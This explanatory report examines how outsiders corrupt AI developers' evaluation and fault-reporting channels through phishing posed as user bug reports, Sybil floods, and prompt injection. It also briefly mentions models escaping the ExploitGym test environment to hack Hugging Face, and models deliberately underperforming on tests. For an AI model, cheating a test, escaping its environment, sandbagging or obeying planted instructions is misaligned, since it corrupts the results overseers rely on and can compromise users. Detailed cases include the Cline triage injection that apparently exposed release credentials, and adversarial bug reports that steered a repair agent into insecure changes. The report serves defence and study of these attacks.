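# Covert manipulation of AI developers' evaluation and incident-reporting channels

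## The channels and how outsiders can corrupt them

AI companies learn about many of their systems' faults from outsiders. Before a release, these include hired testers, academics and contractors who grade a model's answers. Afterwards, they are mostly customers, security researchers and members of the public. What they submit affects which faults a company fixes, how it trains its next model and whether it releases that model. Someone who submits false information can therefore change these decisions without breaking into the company's computers, and can sometimes use the same channel to break in.

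An evaluation channel is any route by which judgements of a model's ability or safety reach its developer, such as tests, paid raters and public rankings. A reporting channel is any route by which people tell a developer or an authority about a fault, misuse or harm, such as support mail, bug reports, hotlines and legal notices. The two overlap in features like the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, which registers a complaint that the developer may later train on.

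### One fault, from complaint to decision

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, and so recommends about twice the right dose of a medicine. She can press the thumbs-down button, write to customer support or fill in a form for reporting harmful content. She might also try a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report genuine security faults.

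*FLARE-AI*, an audit of reporting systems for AI (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), defines a "flaw" as any condition that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, written or implied. Her discovery fits that definition. It is also a "hazard", meaning a set of conditions that may lead to harm, and it becomes an "incident" once a child has taken the wrong dose. "Vulnerability" has almost the same definition as "hazard", but it comes from software security, where people usually have an attacker in mind.

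Her report then joins a queue for triage, where a person or a language model sorts incoming reports into genuine, false, urgent and minor. To reproduce the error, the reviewer needs to know the model's version and whether she used the website, a programming interface or another company's app. Longpre and colleagues found that most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box, so the reviewer may have to write back to a stranger with questions. The developer can then fix the fault, log it as a known limitation, notify an authority where the law requires it, or close the ticket.

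How long this takes depends heavily on the valid-report rate, the share of incoming reports that turn out to be genuine. A reviewer opens two reports for every real fault when the rate is 50 per cent, and twenty when it is 5 per cent.

The reviewer also assumes that people who send reports are who they say they are, such as a pharmacist. An attacker can exploit this trust through spear-phishing, which means sending a deceptive message to a chosen employee to obtain access or secrets. The hackers behind the SweetSpecter emails to OpenAI staff posed as users with a problem. The reviewer also assumes that a report only describes something, but if a language model reads the report, text inside it may work as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and the compromise of the coding tool Cline began with it. Finally, when forty accounts complain about the same answer, the reviewer will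 tend to assume they belong to forty people. In a fake-account attack, or Sybil attack, one actor poses as all of them.

### One model, from test to release

Developers test models before release so that they can see problems before users are affected, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), evaluations also form a large part of the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which use them to estimate whether a model has capabilities that could lead to catastrophic harm.

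When a developer tests whether its new model would help an amateur break into a company's network, specialists write the tasks and decide what counts as a dangerous answer. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the reporter Caroline Ryan writes that Anthropic cautioned that scores can change when a question is multiple-choice instead of open-ended, or when the answer options appear in a different order.

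People then run the tests. Some of them do red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its developer's permission to find its weaknesses. Under one developer's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, testers should approximate the full capability that a determined adversary could extract, using the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The developer still treats the result as a lower bound, because techniques for getting more out of a model keep improving.

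Human raters or an automated grader then score the answers. A developer can monitor human raters with seeded check items, which have known right answers and are hidden among the real items. An automated grader is a language model that research papers usually call an LLM judge. Anthropic recommends checking such graders against human experts, Ryan reported. Some of the grading produces preference data, which record which of two answers people preferred or how they rated a single answer. Developers use these data to rank or train models. Finally, managers weigh the scores and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards first or hold it back.

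An outsider could influence this process by grading carelessly or with a slant as a contractor, voting in a public ranking, or writing text that an automated grader will read. A distorted grade on a test of dangerous capabilities could affect whether a model is released, while a distorted ranking mostly affects its reputation.

### What the forms ask for and what they leave out

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms they read between July 2025 and January 2026, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found little agreement among the forms on what to report or how. Eight of the systems show the range:

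| Reporting system | What it accepts | Required fields, of total | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through the bounty platform HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 of 9–20 | Yes |
| OpenAI, through the bounty platform Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 of 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content report form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 of 12–15 | No |
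| Google, AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 of 10–12 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center, Carnegie Mellon University | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 of 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 of 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | 15 of 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 of 19 | Yes |

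Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Anonymity protects reporters who fear retaliation, but it also makes their claims harder to verify and the reporters harder to contact. Requiring a name helps little unless somebody checks it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests tying reports to a verified identity as a possible defence against spurious ones. This would shift the burden onto honest people who have reasons to hide their identity.

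The length of a reporting form is also a compromise. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that long forms would discourage them from reporting, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail for triage. *FLARE-AI* describes a reporting tool of the same name that the team built. To balance these needs, its form has six required fields and shows further questions only when they apply. Reporters can send one submission to several developers and databases at once, which saves them a lot of copying. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, though, that people could abuse the distribution system if it lacked proper access controls.

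Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 had no public reporting channel, not even a security contact address. About 40 per cent ran a paid bounty, and another 16 per cent took reports without paying. Just 48 vendors mentioned AI-specific faults, and some did so only to exclude them.

Most of these programmes would probably have rejected the pharmacist's report. Of the seven policies that mentioned hallucination, meaning false statements that a model generates, one accepted reports of it. The figures were 10 of 22 for harmful or insecure output and 3 of 11 for jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model past its safety rules. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Vendors explained the exclusions by saying that some of these faults are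 hard to reproduce or have no clear security impact, and OpenAI argued that model safety issues are not standalone bugs that it can fix directly. Still, discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues matched to vendors, while 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems through these policies. Eight vendors directed people to another address or form, but without a reward.

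Those figures stop in August 2025. In March, OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that fall short of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Its safety and security teams triage the submissions together and can pass them between the two programmes. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, but OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. A flaw that makes a model confuse pounds with kilograms might just qualify. The programme also covers ways of manipulating the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, which is relevant to stopping fake-account attacks.

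### Three means and four aims

Outsiders can corrupt a channel in three broad ways, and one attack can use them all. Deception is lying about who is speaking or what happened. Pressure is the use of threats, public shaming or similar means to punish or deter honest judgements. Planted information is material that the attacker leaves where a reviewer or a model will later read it, such as a doctored log or a web page containing a prompt injection.

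Attackers can have different aims, which the pharmacist's queue can illustrate. Someone who wants access might pose as a worried pharmacist and try to get a password or other secret from the reviewer. Someone who wants to hide the dosing fault might bury it under favourable ratings. Reporting a false problem could lead the developer to withdraw a feature that works. An attacker who wants to exhaust the reviewers can send a large number of reports, whatever they say. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports with small changes of wording could flood a system, and proposed software that matches reports by meaning instead of exact text.

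*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on incident reports about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The experts raised some elaborate possible threats, though the paper documents no case of any of them. An attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack that leaves no trace in the report. Another could attack a company that has a duty to report, purely to make the report reveal its secrets. If an authority publishes only combined figures, a competitor could submit crafted reports of its own and work out from the totals what happened to a rival. The paper also notes that attackers in practice have overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with software suppliers, because these are cheaper and more reliable. This is a reason to expect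 attackers to try to gain access before they try anything subtler.

Among outsiders who might corrupt these channels, bounty seekers have the most obvious motive, because developers publicly offer them money. OpenAI's security bounty has rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Someone who can produce plausible reports at almost no cost profits if a few of them earn a bounty, and exhausts the reviewers as a side effect.

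Competitors might corrupt these channels to get a rival's secrets, improve their own ranking or delay somebody else's launch. AI companies have guarded against this, but no case is documented. When the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026, both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that AI companies worry about evaluators' staff carrying proprietary information to rivals.

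The motives of the remaining groups are largely inferred. Criminals would gain credentials, or more time to exploit an unfixed fault. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises the possibility that attackers could use false reports to distract regulators from real incidents. States would gain access to valuable technology, and might also want a foreign model to look more dangerous than it is, or a domestic one to look safer than it is. Campaigners could want evidence of a bias they are sure exists, or a model whose answers favor their views.

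### Where the subject stops

A model that games its own test is a different problem from outside manipulation. In July 2026 OpenAI was running models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test from the University of California, Berkeley, when the models broke out of their test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face in search of answers. Doan and Anderson reported in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that the test's designers had expected models to look for shortcuts and built in a way to detect them. Models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, a possibility that Anthropic discusses in its 2026 Risk Report, as covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In both situations the model being tested corrupts the result, so checking the identity of reporters or raters would not help. Anthropic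 does allow that a human might instruct a model to underperform, and that case would belong here if the human were an outsider. A developer that silences its own staff is also a separate problem, relevant here only where the laws that create duties to report also protect the people who come forward.

A short search of news reports and research papers turned up no public case of an outsider changing the result of a developer's safety evaluation. The closest case was an accident. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from third-party test environments. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* traces these to a misconfiguration at the testing firm Irregular, which said that its customers' disclosures all stemmed from the same issue in one scenario. Nobody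 appears to have tampered with anything, but one supplier's mistake affected tests for more than one developer.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred. The SC Media commentary points out that testing contracts tend to cover the particular engagement but not the underlying infrastructure, so a developer may be unable to find out months later whether a faulty set-up affected its own runs. Deliberate interference would presumably be even harder to trace. Outsiders would also struggle to learn of it. METR and Redwood, for example, gave OpenAI a 61-page report on their visit and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

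## Hackers who posed as users with a problem to report

In May 2024 a hacking group wrote to several OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The hackers wanted the employees to open an attachment that would give the group control of a computer inside the company.

### The emails to OpenAI

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) attributes the emails to a suspected China-based group of that name, previously known for pursuing political targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The attachment was a compressed file called "some problems". An employee who opened its contents would have seen a document listing error messages from ChatGPT while SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan, started running in the background. This malware lets an outsider operate a computer, take screenshots and copy files.

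Support staff can't follow the usual phishing advice to be suspicious of strangers who send unexpected attachments, because much of their genuine mail fits that description and it's their job to open it. Customers often write from free email accounts, as these hackers did, and attach logs and screenshots that a reviewer may need to reproduce the fault. The decoy document would have reassured the victim afterwards, since it contained the list of error messages that the email had promised.

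The sender also wanted an introduction to "technical personnel", according to the *Security Brief* that the email security company Proofpoint published that May. This suggests another advantage of the disguise, since an engineer would have received the request from a trusted colleague if a support worker had forwarded it.

OpenAI learned of the emails from an outside source it considered credible, which warned that SweetSpecter was writing to employees at both their corporate and personal addresses. OpenAI's security team contacted the people it thought the group had targeted and found that existing controls had already kept the messages out of their corporate mail. Without the tip, OpenAI might not have known that someone was pursuing particular employees, some of them at personal addresses that a company's filters don't cover. OpenAI describes the attempts as failures, although its finding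 that messages were blocked concerns corporate accounts.

The tip also helped OpenAI find ChatGPT accounts that the group was probably using. OpenAI found them while tracing the infrastructure behind the emails, and banned them. The users had asked for, among other things, attachment names that would avoid being blocked. OpenAI judged that its models had given them nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere.

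### How well the two accounts match

Proofpoint described the campaign five months before OpenAI did, without naming the company involved. It counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* reported at the time that the sender claimed to have trouble with an AI tool used for work.

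Both companies were almost certainly describing the same campaign. Proofpoint's list of malicious files includes one with the same name as OpenAI's, first seen on 8 May 2024. The malware and the group also match, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email. Two years later, ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* listed OpenAI employees among the group's targets. The people Proofpoint counted may not all have been employees, because a "direct connection" could include outside collaborators.

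The evidence that the hackers were Chinese is weaker. Cisco Talos, a security research group, had examined earlier SugarGh0st attacks and found names in Simplified Chinese in the properties of two decoy documents. Proofpoint found similar language traces, but such traces are easy to fake, and it said it had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, though it couldn't confidently tie the campaign to a particular state objective. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) notes that China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of hacking.

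### Impostors who asked for expert advice

In February 2026 an AI policy analyst at an American think tank received an email that seemed to come from a senior Anthropic employee. It asked for feedback on the military's use of Anthropic's model Claude, a controversial subject at the time. This time the impostor posed as a developer's employee and targeted an outsider. The request was plausible because developers often ask outside experts for criticism.

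Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes the email to a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. In July the group impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and then the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) describes invitations to join a fictitious advisory committee on AI policy or contribute to a Senate committee's report.

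The first emails contained no malicious link, so a filter looking for one would have found nothing. The group sent a link only after a target replied. It led to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and a fake login window. The page relayed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers, so the password and one-time code would work normally while the attackers captured the session cookie, which a service uses to recognize someone who has already logged in. The attackers could then use the account without logging in themselves.

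Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, received an invitation in Parker's name to join a new AI policy project. He told Reuters that it "felt slightly, nebulously off", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*. He checked with others in the field and realised that the sender was an impostor. Parker knew of two people, including Engler, who had received suspicious messages in her name.

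Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in this campaign too, at a handful of organisations. It based the attribution on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, notes that Proofpoint's report doesn't directly link the activity to the Chinese government or state whether the group got into any accounts.

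The evidence in both cases shows an attempt to steal access. Nobody has shown that SweetSpecter or TA419 altered an evaluation, suppressed a genuine report or planned to do either. TA419's known targets worked on regulation, export controls and national strategy, and Proofpoint thought the group was interested in American policymaking as well as technology. Still, a similar request for feedback could easily be sent to someone who tests models.

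### Other approaches in 2026

Most of the other impersonation campaigns reported in 2026 used AI companies' names to attract as many victims as possible. In June, Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reported a growing number of campaigns that used names such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. In November, TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* covered fake event pages that asked visitors to log in with their work accounts and offered rewards such as a free ChatGPT subscription. An evaluator could fall for one of these campaigns, but there is no sign that they targeted evaluators.

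AI companies are also preparing for in-person approaches. OpenAI's security training includes a scenario in which a stranger befriends an employee at a playground and gradually turns the conversation to work, according to a Wall Street Journal report that NDTV Profit's *Sex, Bribes And Spies* summarises. Anthropic and Google have reportedly given employees similar warnings. Other impostors apply for jobs or invent supporters to pressure a reviewer.

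A brief search of news up to late November 2026 found no second public case of hackers posing as users with a fault to report. Other cases may not have been made public, since a company that blocks such an email has no particular reason to announce it.

### What an intruder could do with an evaluator's mailbox

No public report describes a hacker inside the mailbox of someone who evaluates AI models, so the possible consequences can only be inferred. A useful precedent from outside AI is a set of intrusions by COLD RELIC, a group that the US Department of Justice places within Russia's Federal Security Service. Google described the intrusions in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Russian spies turn one cloud breach into a stepping stone* (2026) recounts how the group took over an administrator's account at one organisation and stayed for several months. It downloaded the entire cloud drive,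 copied inboxes to outside email programs and deleted security alerts. It later posed as one of the organisation's employees to phish someone at another organisation.

An evaluator's account would normally have fewer permissions than an administrator's, but the emails alone could be useful to an attacker. They might include details of unfixed faults, draft results for an unreleased model, or test questions that a rival could train its own model on. They would also show who else works on the evaluation and how they write to one another, which would help with the next impersonation.

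A hacker might learn more from an account belonging to one of the developer's own engineers. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays press reports that OpenAI employees with access to its source code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

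An intruder who could also send mail might attach doctored results to an existing conversation, or delete a developer's follow-up question before the evaluator saw it. More subtly, the intruder might tell the developer that an earlier fault report was a mistake, which the developer would be glad to hear and might not ask to have proved.

Such changes would be hard to sustain. Test runs usually leave logs, evaluators have colleagues who might notice, and a false number could be discovered on the next call. Altering anything could also expose an intruder who might otherwise read the mail for months. Spying therefore seems much more likely than tampering. The way evaluators work can reduce both risks. For example, METR and Redwood's use of OpenAI's devices presumably kept much of the sensitive material out of their researchers' ordinary mailboxes.

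### What the safeguards cost a team that strangers must be able to reach

A company could avoid emails like SweetSpecter's by refusing mail from strangers, but it would lose most of its reports. Stricter filtering would lose fewer, but it might discard a security researcher's evidence because the file looks malicious, leaving the fault unreported.

Filters can also miss attacks that use a legitimate service. In June 2026, attackers created ChatGPT workspaces named after real companies and invited those companies' employees to join. Antipov (2026) explains in *Вам письмо от OpenAI!* that the invitations came from OpenAI's genuine address and passed the usual mail checks.

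Staff can isolate attachments by opening them on a temporary virtual computer that has no access to company files or accounts, and deleting that computer afterwards. This would probably have contained SugarGh0st, because an attacker who took control of the temporary computer would have found little of use on it. It wouldn't have stopped TA419, whose fake login page could steal a password typed on any machine. Isolation requires nothing extra from the sender, but it adds time to every report with an attachment, so reviewers with long queues will be tempted to skip it. Accepting only pasted text and images would be quicker, but it would turn away people whose evidence doesn't fit either format.

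Proofpoint recommended a different defence against TA419, which was to use logins tied to the genuine website, such as passkeys. A passkey is a digital key, often stored on a phone or computer, that replaces the password. It won't work on an imitation site, so a false page gets nothing it can pass on to the real one. The organisation has to set up the keys and help people who lose them, but strangers can report faults just as before. For a team that has to stay open to the public, this probably offers the best balance of protection and inconvenience among the safeguards here.

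Passkeys don't stop every attack, though. The false event pages gave some visitors a code to enter on Microsoft's real login page. According to Arab48's *مؤتمرات وهمية* (2026), the code belonged to a login the attacker had started, so entering it and approving the request let the attacker in. A passkey wouldn't prevent this, because the victim is on Microsoft's real site. Organisations can disable this kind of login where they don't need it.

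Repairing a break-in also takes more than changing the password. COLD RELIC added its own passkeys to accounts it had taken over, and these kept working after password resets. In at least one other case, the group kept its access because the victim changed the passwords but left the hijacked sessions open. Independent evaluators are a further difficulty for developers because they may use accounts that the developer doesn't manage.

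Confirming the sender's identity through a second channel exposed the false Parker, and Proofpoint also advises doing this. The recipient has to choose the channel. COLD RELIC approached its second victim through an encrypted messaging app, so a conversation on another app does not confirm a stranger's identity if the stranger suggested it. For an invitation from a well-known expert, the check takes a phone call and perhaps a day's delay.

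It works much less well for an unknown customer, because there may be nobody to ask. OpenAI could stop accepting anonymous reports and require people to log in to a ChatGPT account first, but SweetSpecter's operators probably had their own accounts.

The team can often check a report without verifying who sent it. The pharmacist who found the dosing error could paste her question and the chatbot's answer into a form, and a reviewer could try to reproduce the error without opening a file or knowing her name. The sender's identity matters much more when the sender asks an employee to run something, log in somewhere or share non-public information.

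## A bug report that gave orders to the triage software

Cline is an open-source AI tool that writes and edits code. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, a website where anyone with an account can file a bug report. On 21 December 2025 they began using Claude to triage those reports and reply to the senders, which meant the model had to read text from strangers. Eight weeks later, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, probably with a credential stolen through the triage system.

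### How a title could reach the release credentials

Cline let any GitHub user start the triage job by filing a report. The job copied the report's title straight into Claude's instructions, so a title could carry a prompt injection. The security researcher Adnan Khan tried this on a copy of Cline's code and reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that Claude followed the planted instructions in every attempt.

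This would have mattered much less if Claude could only sort reports, but Cline had also let it run commands on the temporary computer where it worked. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) concedes that this amounted to letting every GitHub user run commands there.

The triage job couldn't change Cline's code and held no credentials for publishing it, but it shared a cache with the job that built a test version of Cline every night. Automated jobs keep files in a cache so that they don't have to fetch them again. Someone who controlled the triage job could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would later load them. The nightly job held credentials for publishing test versions, which also worked for ordinary releases because the sites that distribute Cline tied them to the publisher or to the whole package.

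Cline had unintentionally given strangers access to its releases through three permissions, all of which an attacker needed. It had let strangers write to the model, let the model run commands, and let the model's workspace share files with the release process.

Other projects have made similar mistakes. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a scan of 13,392 automated jobs that use AI agents on GitHub. The researchers confirmed 496 flaws that an outsider could exploit under the study's assumptions. They did not look for evidence that anyone had exploited them.

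### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email to the contact address on Cline's security page. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January and sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January. He emailed again on 7 February and received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the triage system within 30 minutes. The company first replied to him the next day. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable, and Rizwan confirms that the company left the report unaddressed until Khan went public.

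By then a hostile report had already arrived. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted report from a public archive of GitHub activity. It was filed on 28 January from an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation. Five minutes later the sender closed it and changed the title to "user error", so that it would look like a customer's mistake to anyone glancing at the list. The channel had failed in two ways. The model could take orders from a false report, and Cline's staff had left a true report unanswered for almost four weeks, though it would have let them close the flaw in time.

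The attacker may have got the idea from Khan's tests, but not from his article, which appeared 12 days after the hostile report. Khan had run the tests on a public copy of Cline's code, where anyone could see his trial reports from 2 January, and Bargury concludes that the attacker copied one of them. The flaw was therefore partly public while Cline's staff left Khan's private warning unread or unanswered.

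Bargury believes the attacker was a bounty hunter, because the same account had just probed a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for people looking for flaws, and because the eventual release was fairly harmless. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

The evidence also doesn't establish that the hostile report led to the theft of the credential. Khan noticed failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like signs of a tampered cache, but he couldn't tell whether the intruder had entered through the triage system. Rizwan explains how someone could have stolen the credential but doesn't prove that it happened that way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" used this route.

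### Why the credential still worked

After removing the triage system, Cline began replacing every credential an intruder might have copied. It replaced those for the two sites that distribute its code-editor extension. The remaining credential was a token (a kind of password for software) for npm, the public registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. Staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

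Cline had a chance to discover the mistake. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to have working credentials for npm and for Open VSX, one of the extension sites. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old credentials. On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used the token that was still valid to publish version 2.3.0.

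The tip was apparently half wrong, because Cline says the Open VSX credential no longer worked. Cline also had reason to doubt the tip because it was anonymous and its author was boasting of a theft. But testing the old token would have shown whether it still worked. Cline now requires staff to test the credential itself when they replace one, and it admitted to Khan that it should have investigated his message more carefully.

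The stolen token might also have been useless if Cline had finished switching to a safer way of publishing, in which the build system receives a short-lived credential for each release. According to Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, Cline had already adopted this method. The company had apparently left the older one switched on. Since the incident, Cline has published its npm releases only by the safer method.

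### What the unauthorised release did

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source AI agent, but these users hadn't asked for it. Cline released a corrected version after about eight hours and revoked the token. Its extensions for code editors were unaffected. The company compared its releases since 21 December with its own records and source code, and found no other unauthorised version. It also says that nobody accessed user data.

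The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), published by the security company StepSecurity. It counts downloads rather than people, and one developer may install a package on several machines, while automated build systems can download it many times a day. The figure is plausible, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, or roughly 4,700 in an average eight hours. It is unknown how many computers ended up with OpenClaw, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations that day.

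Security companies disagreed about how dangerous this was. Likhith warned that OpenClaw could give an attacker a lasting foothold because it has broad access to a computer and keeps running in the background. Plate, of Endor Labs, a competitor, pointed out that the release installed the program without starting its background service, and thought the incident resembled a prank. His reading fits the evidence better. Still, users were lucky, because the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware. The extension was also at risk until 9 February.

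### Fifty-one fake bug reports

The attack on Cline depended on an instruction hidden in a bug report's title. A bug report can also mislead an AI agent by making a false claim about the code. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) showed this in an experiment on automated program repair that began in 2025. In automated program repair, a language model reads a bug report and writes a code change meant to fix the bug.

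The team used a small language model to write 51 fake reports about five widely used open-source projects, including the web framework Django. Many looked like ordinary complaints. One claimed that a recent security fix had broken the sender's application and asked the developers to undo it. The team submitted the reports to private copies of the projects, where SWE-agent, a repair system running on Claude Sonnet 4, handled them. A security researcher and a penetration tester then judged whether each change did what the attacker wanted.

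SWE-agent produced a change for every report, and 46 of the 51 changes (90 per cent) served the attacker's purpose. The team also tried to catch the attacks by filtering the reports before the repair and by having Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, comment on the finished changes.

| Purpose of the fake report | Reports | Succeeded | Caught by the best single filter | Drew a security comment from Copilot |
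|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Attack the system that tests new code | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Waste effort on a realistic but pointless problem | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Make the repair system do unrelated work | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 30 |

Two versions of Meta's PromptGuard, a filter built to detect prompt injection, flagged only three reports between them, and Meta's LlamaGuard, which looks for harmful intent, flagged none. This is understandable, since a polite request to undo a change doesn't look like an attack unless the reviewer knows that the change closed a security hole.

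The best filter was a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o4-mini, with a short instruction to look for anything suspicious. It caught 47 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 genuine reports from one project. Even that false-alarm rate could be a problem, because fake reports may be rare. If one report in a hundred were hostile, a filter with these rates would raise about seven alarms for each attack it caught. Making o4-mini answer in a fixed format reduced the false alarms from three to one, but it also reduced the number of fakes caught from 24 to 18.

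Checking the finished change helped but took more work. Most of Copilot's useful warnings were in places where a busy reviewer might overlook them, and a person still had to judge what they meant. The projects' own automated tests failed outright on only 12 of the 51 changes, and CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known kinds of weakness, flagged none. The best filter and Copilot together caught 35 of the 51 attacks.

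Each fake report cost about $0.0003 to write. Screening one with o4-mini cost $0.0027, and an average repair attempt cost $0.87. Przymus and colleagues stress that this strongly favours the attacker, who could send a thousand reports for about 30 cents and cause some $870 of computing. The same prices also support using a filter, because screening those thousand reports would cost under $3 and, at the measured rate, avoid about $400 of repairs. These sums exclude the time of the people who review the results, which is probably the larger expense.

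The 90 per cent success rate counts attempts in which SWE-agent wrote the harmful change, before any maintainer had accepted it, so it doesn't measure how many attacks would reach users. Two specialists who read the fake reports found them plausible at first glance, but thought a person who looked closely would stop most of them. Requests to undo a security fix and realistic reports designed to waste time were harder to recognise. The team tested only one repair system, with a model released in 2025, so the rates for newer systems could be quite different.

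Attacks on working systems still succeeded in 2026. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) reports that the security company Noma got past the built-in protections of one of GitHub's AI products that July. The agent had refused a planted instruction, but it complied after Noma slightly changed the wording.

### Letting a model read without letting it act

If a filter will miss some attacks, a developer has to limit what a fooled model can do. Cline removed its AI triage and says any future version will be read-only and unable to run commands. Khan had suggested keeping the triage but restricting Claude to reading files and using the few GitHub functions it needed.

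A strict version of this design would let the model choose one label from a fixed list. Ordinary software would check that the label was on the list and then apply it. A hostile report might get the wrong label, but it couldn't trigger any other action. If the model also read each report in a fresh session, a planted instruction couldn't affect the labels of other people's reports. The model could no longer try to reproduce a fault, so the developer would lose some convenience.

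*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of agents on GitHub, found that 94 per cent of the workflows it examined placed constraints on the agent. One project tells its triage agent to apply exactly one priority label. Another, from the software company Elastic, lets an agent edit its local copy of the code but forbids it to submit the changes directly. If a limit exists only as a written instruction, though, a planted instruction may override it. Removing the permission from the agent's account is safer, because the agent then can't perform the action.

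Read access can be dangerous too. The agent that Noma tricked had access to all of an organisation's private code as well as its public projects, and a stranger's report on a public project could make it leak the private code. A triage model should therefore have access only to what it needs to sort the current report.

Separate credentials would have protected Cline even after an intruder took over the triage job. Khan recommended publishing test versions under a different name, with credentials that couldn't publish ordinary releases. Cline has since stopped using the shared cache in any job that handles publishing credentials, which blocks the intruder's route from the triage job to those credentials at an earlier point. Both measures have few drawbacks beyond some setup and slower builds.

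Human approval is harder to judge. Cline told Khan that its ordinary release process already required a maintainer's approval, but the intruder bypassed it with the stolen token, which let anyone who held it publish directly to npm. Approval protects a release only if there is no other way to publish one. Requiring approval before the model could run any command would probably have stopped the attack, provided that the maintainer read the request and didn't click through a long queue. Developers can keep that queue short by asking for approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as running a stranger's code or publishing a release.

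*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested setups with no such approval, where a stranger's contribution starts the agent automatically. It ran 11 kinds of attack against working systems built on agents from four AI providers, and found that countermeasures traded off coverage of attacks against the agent's usefulness.

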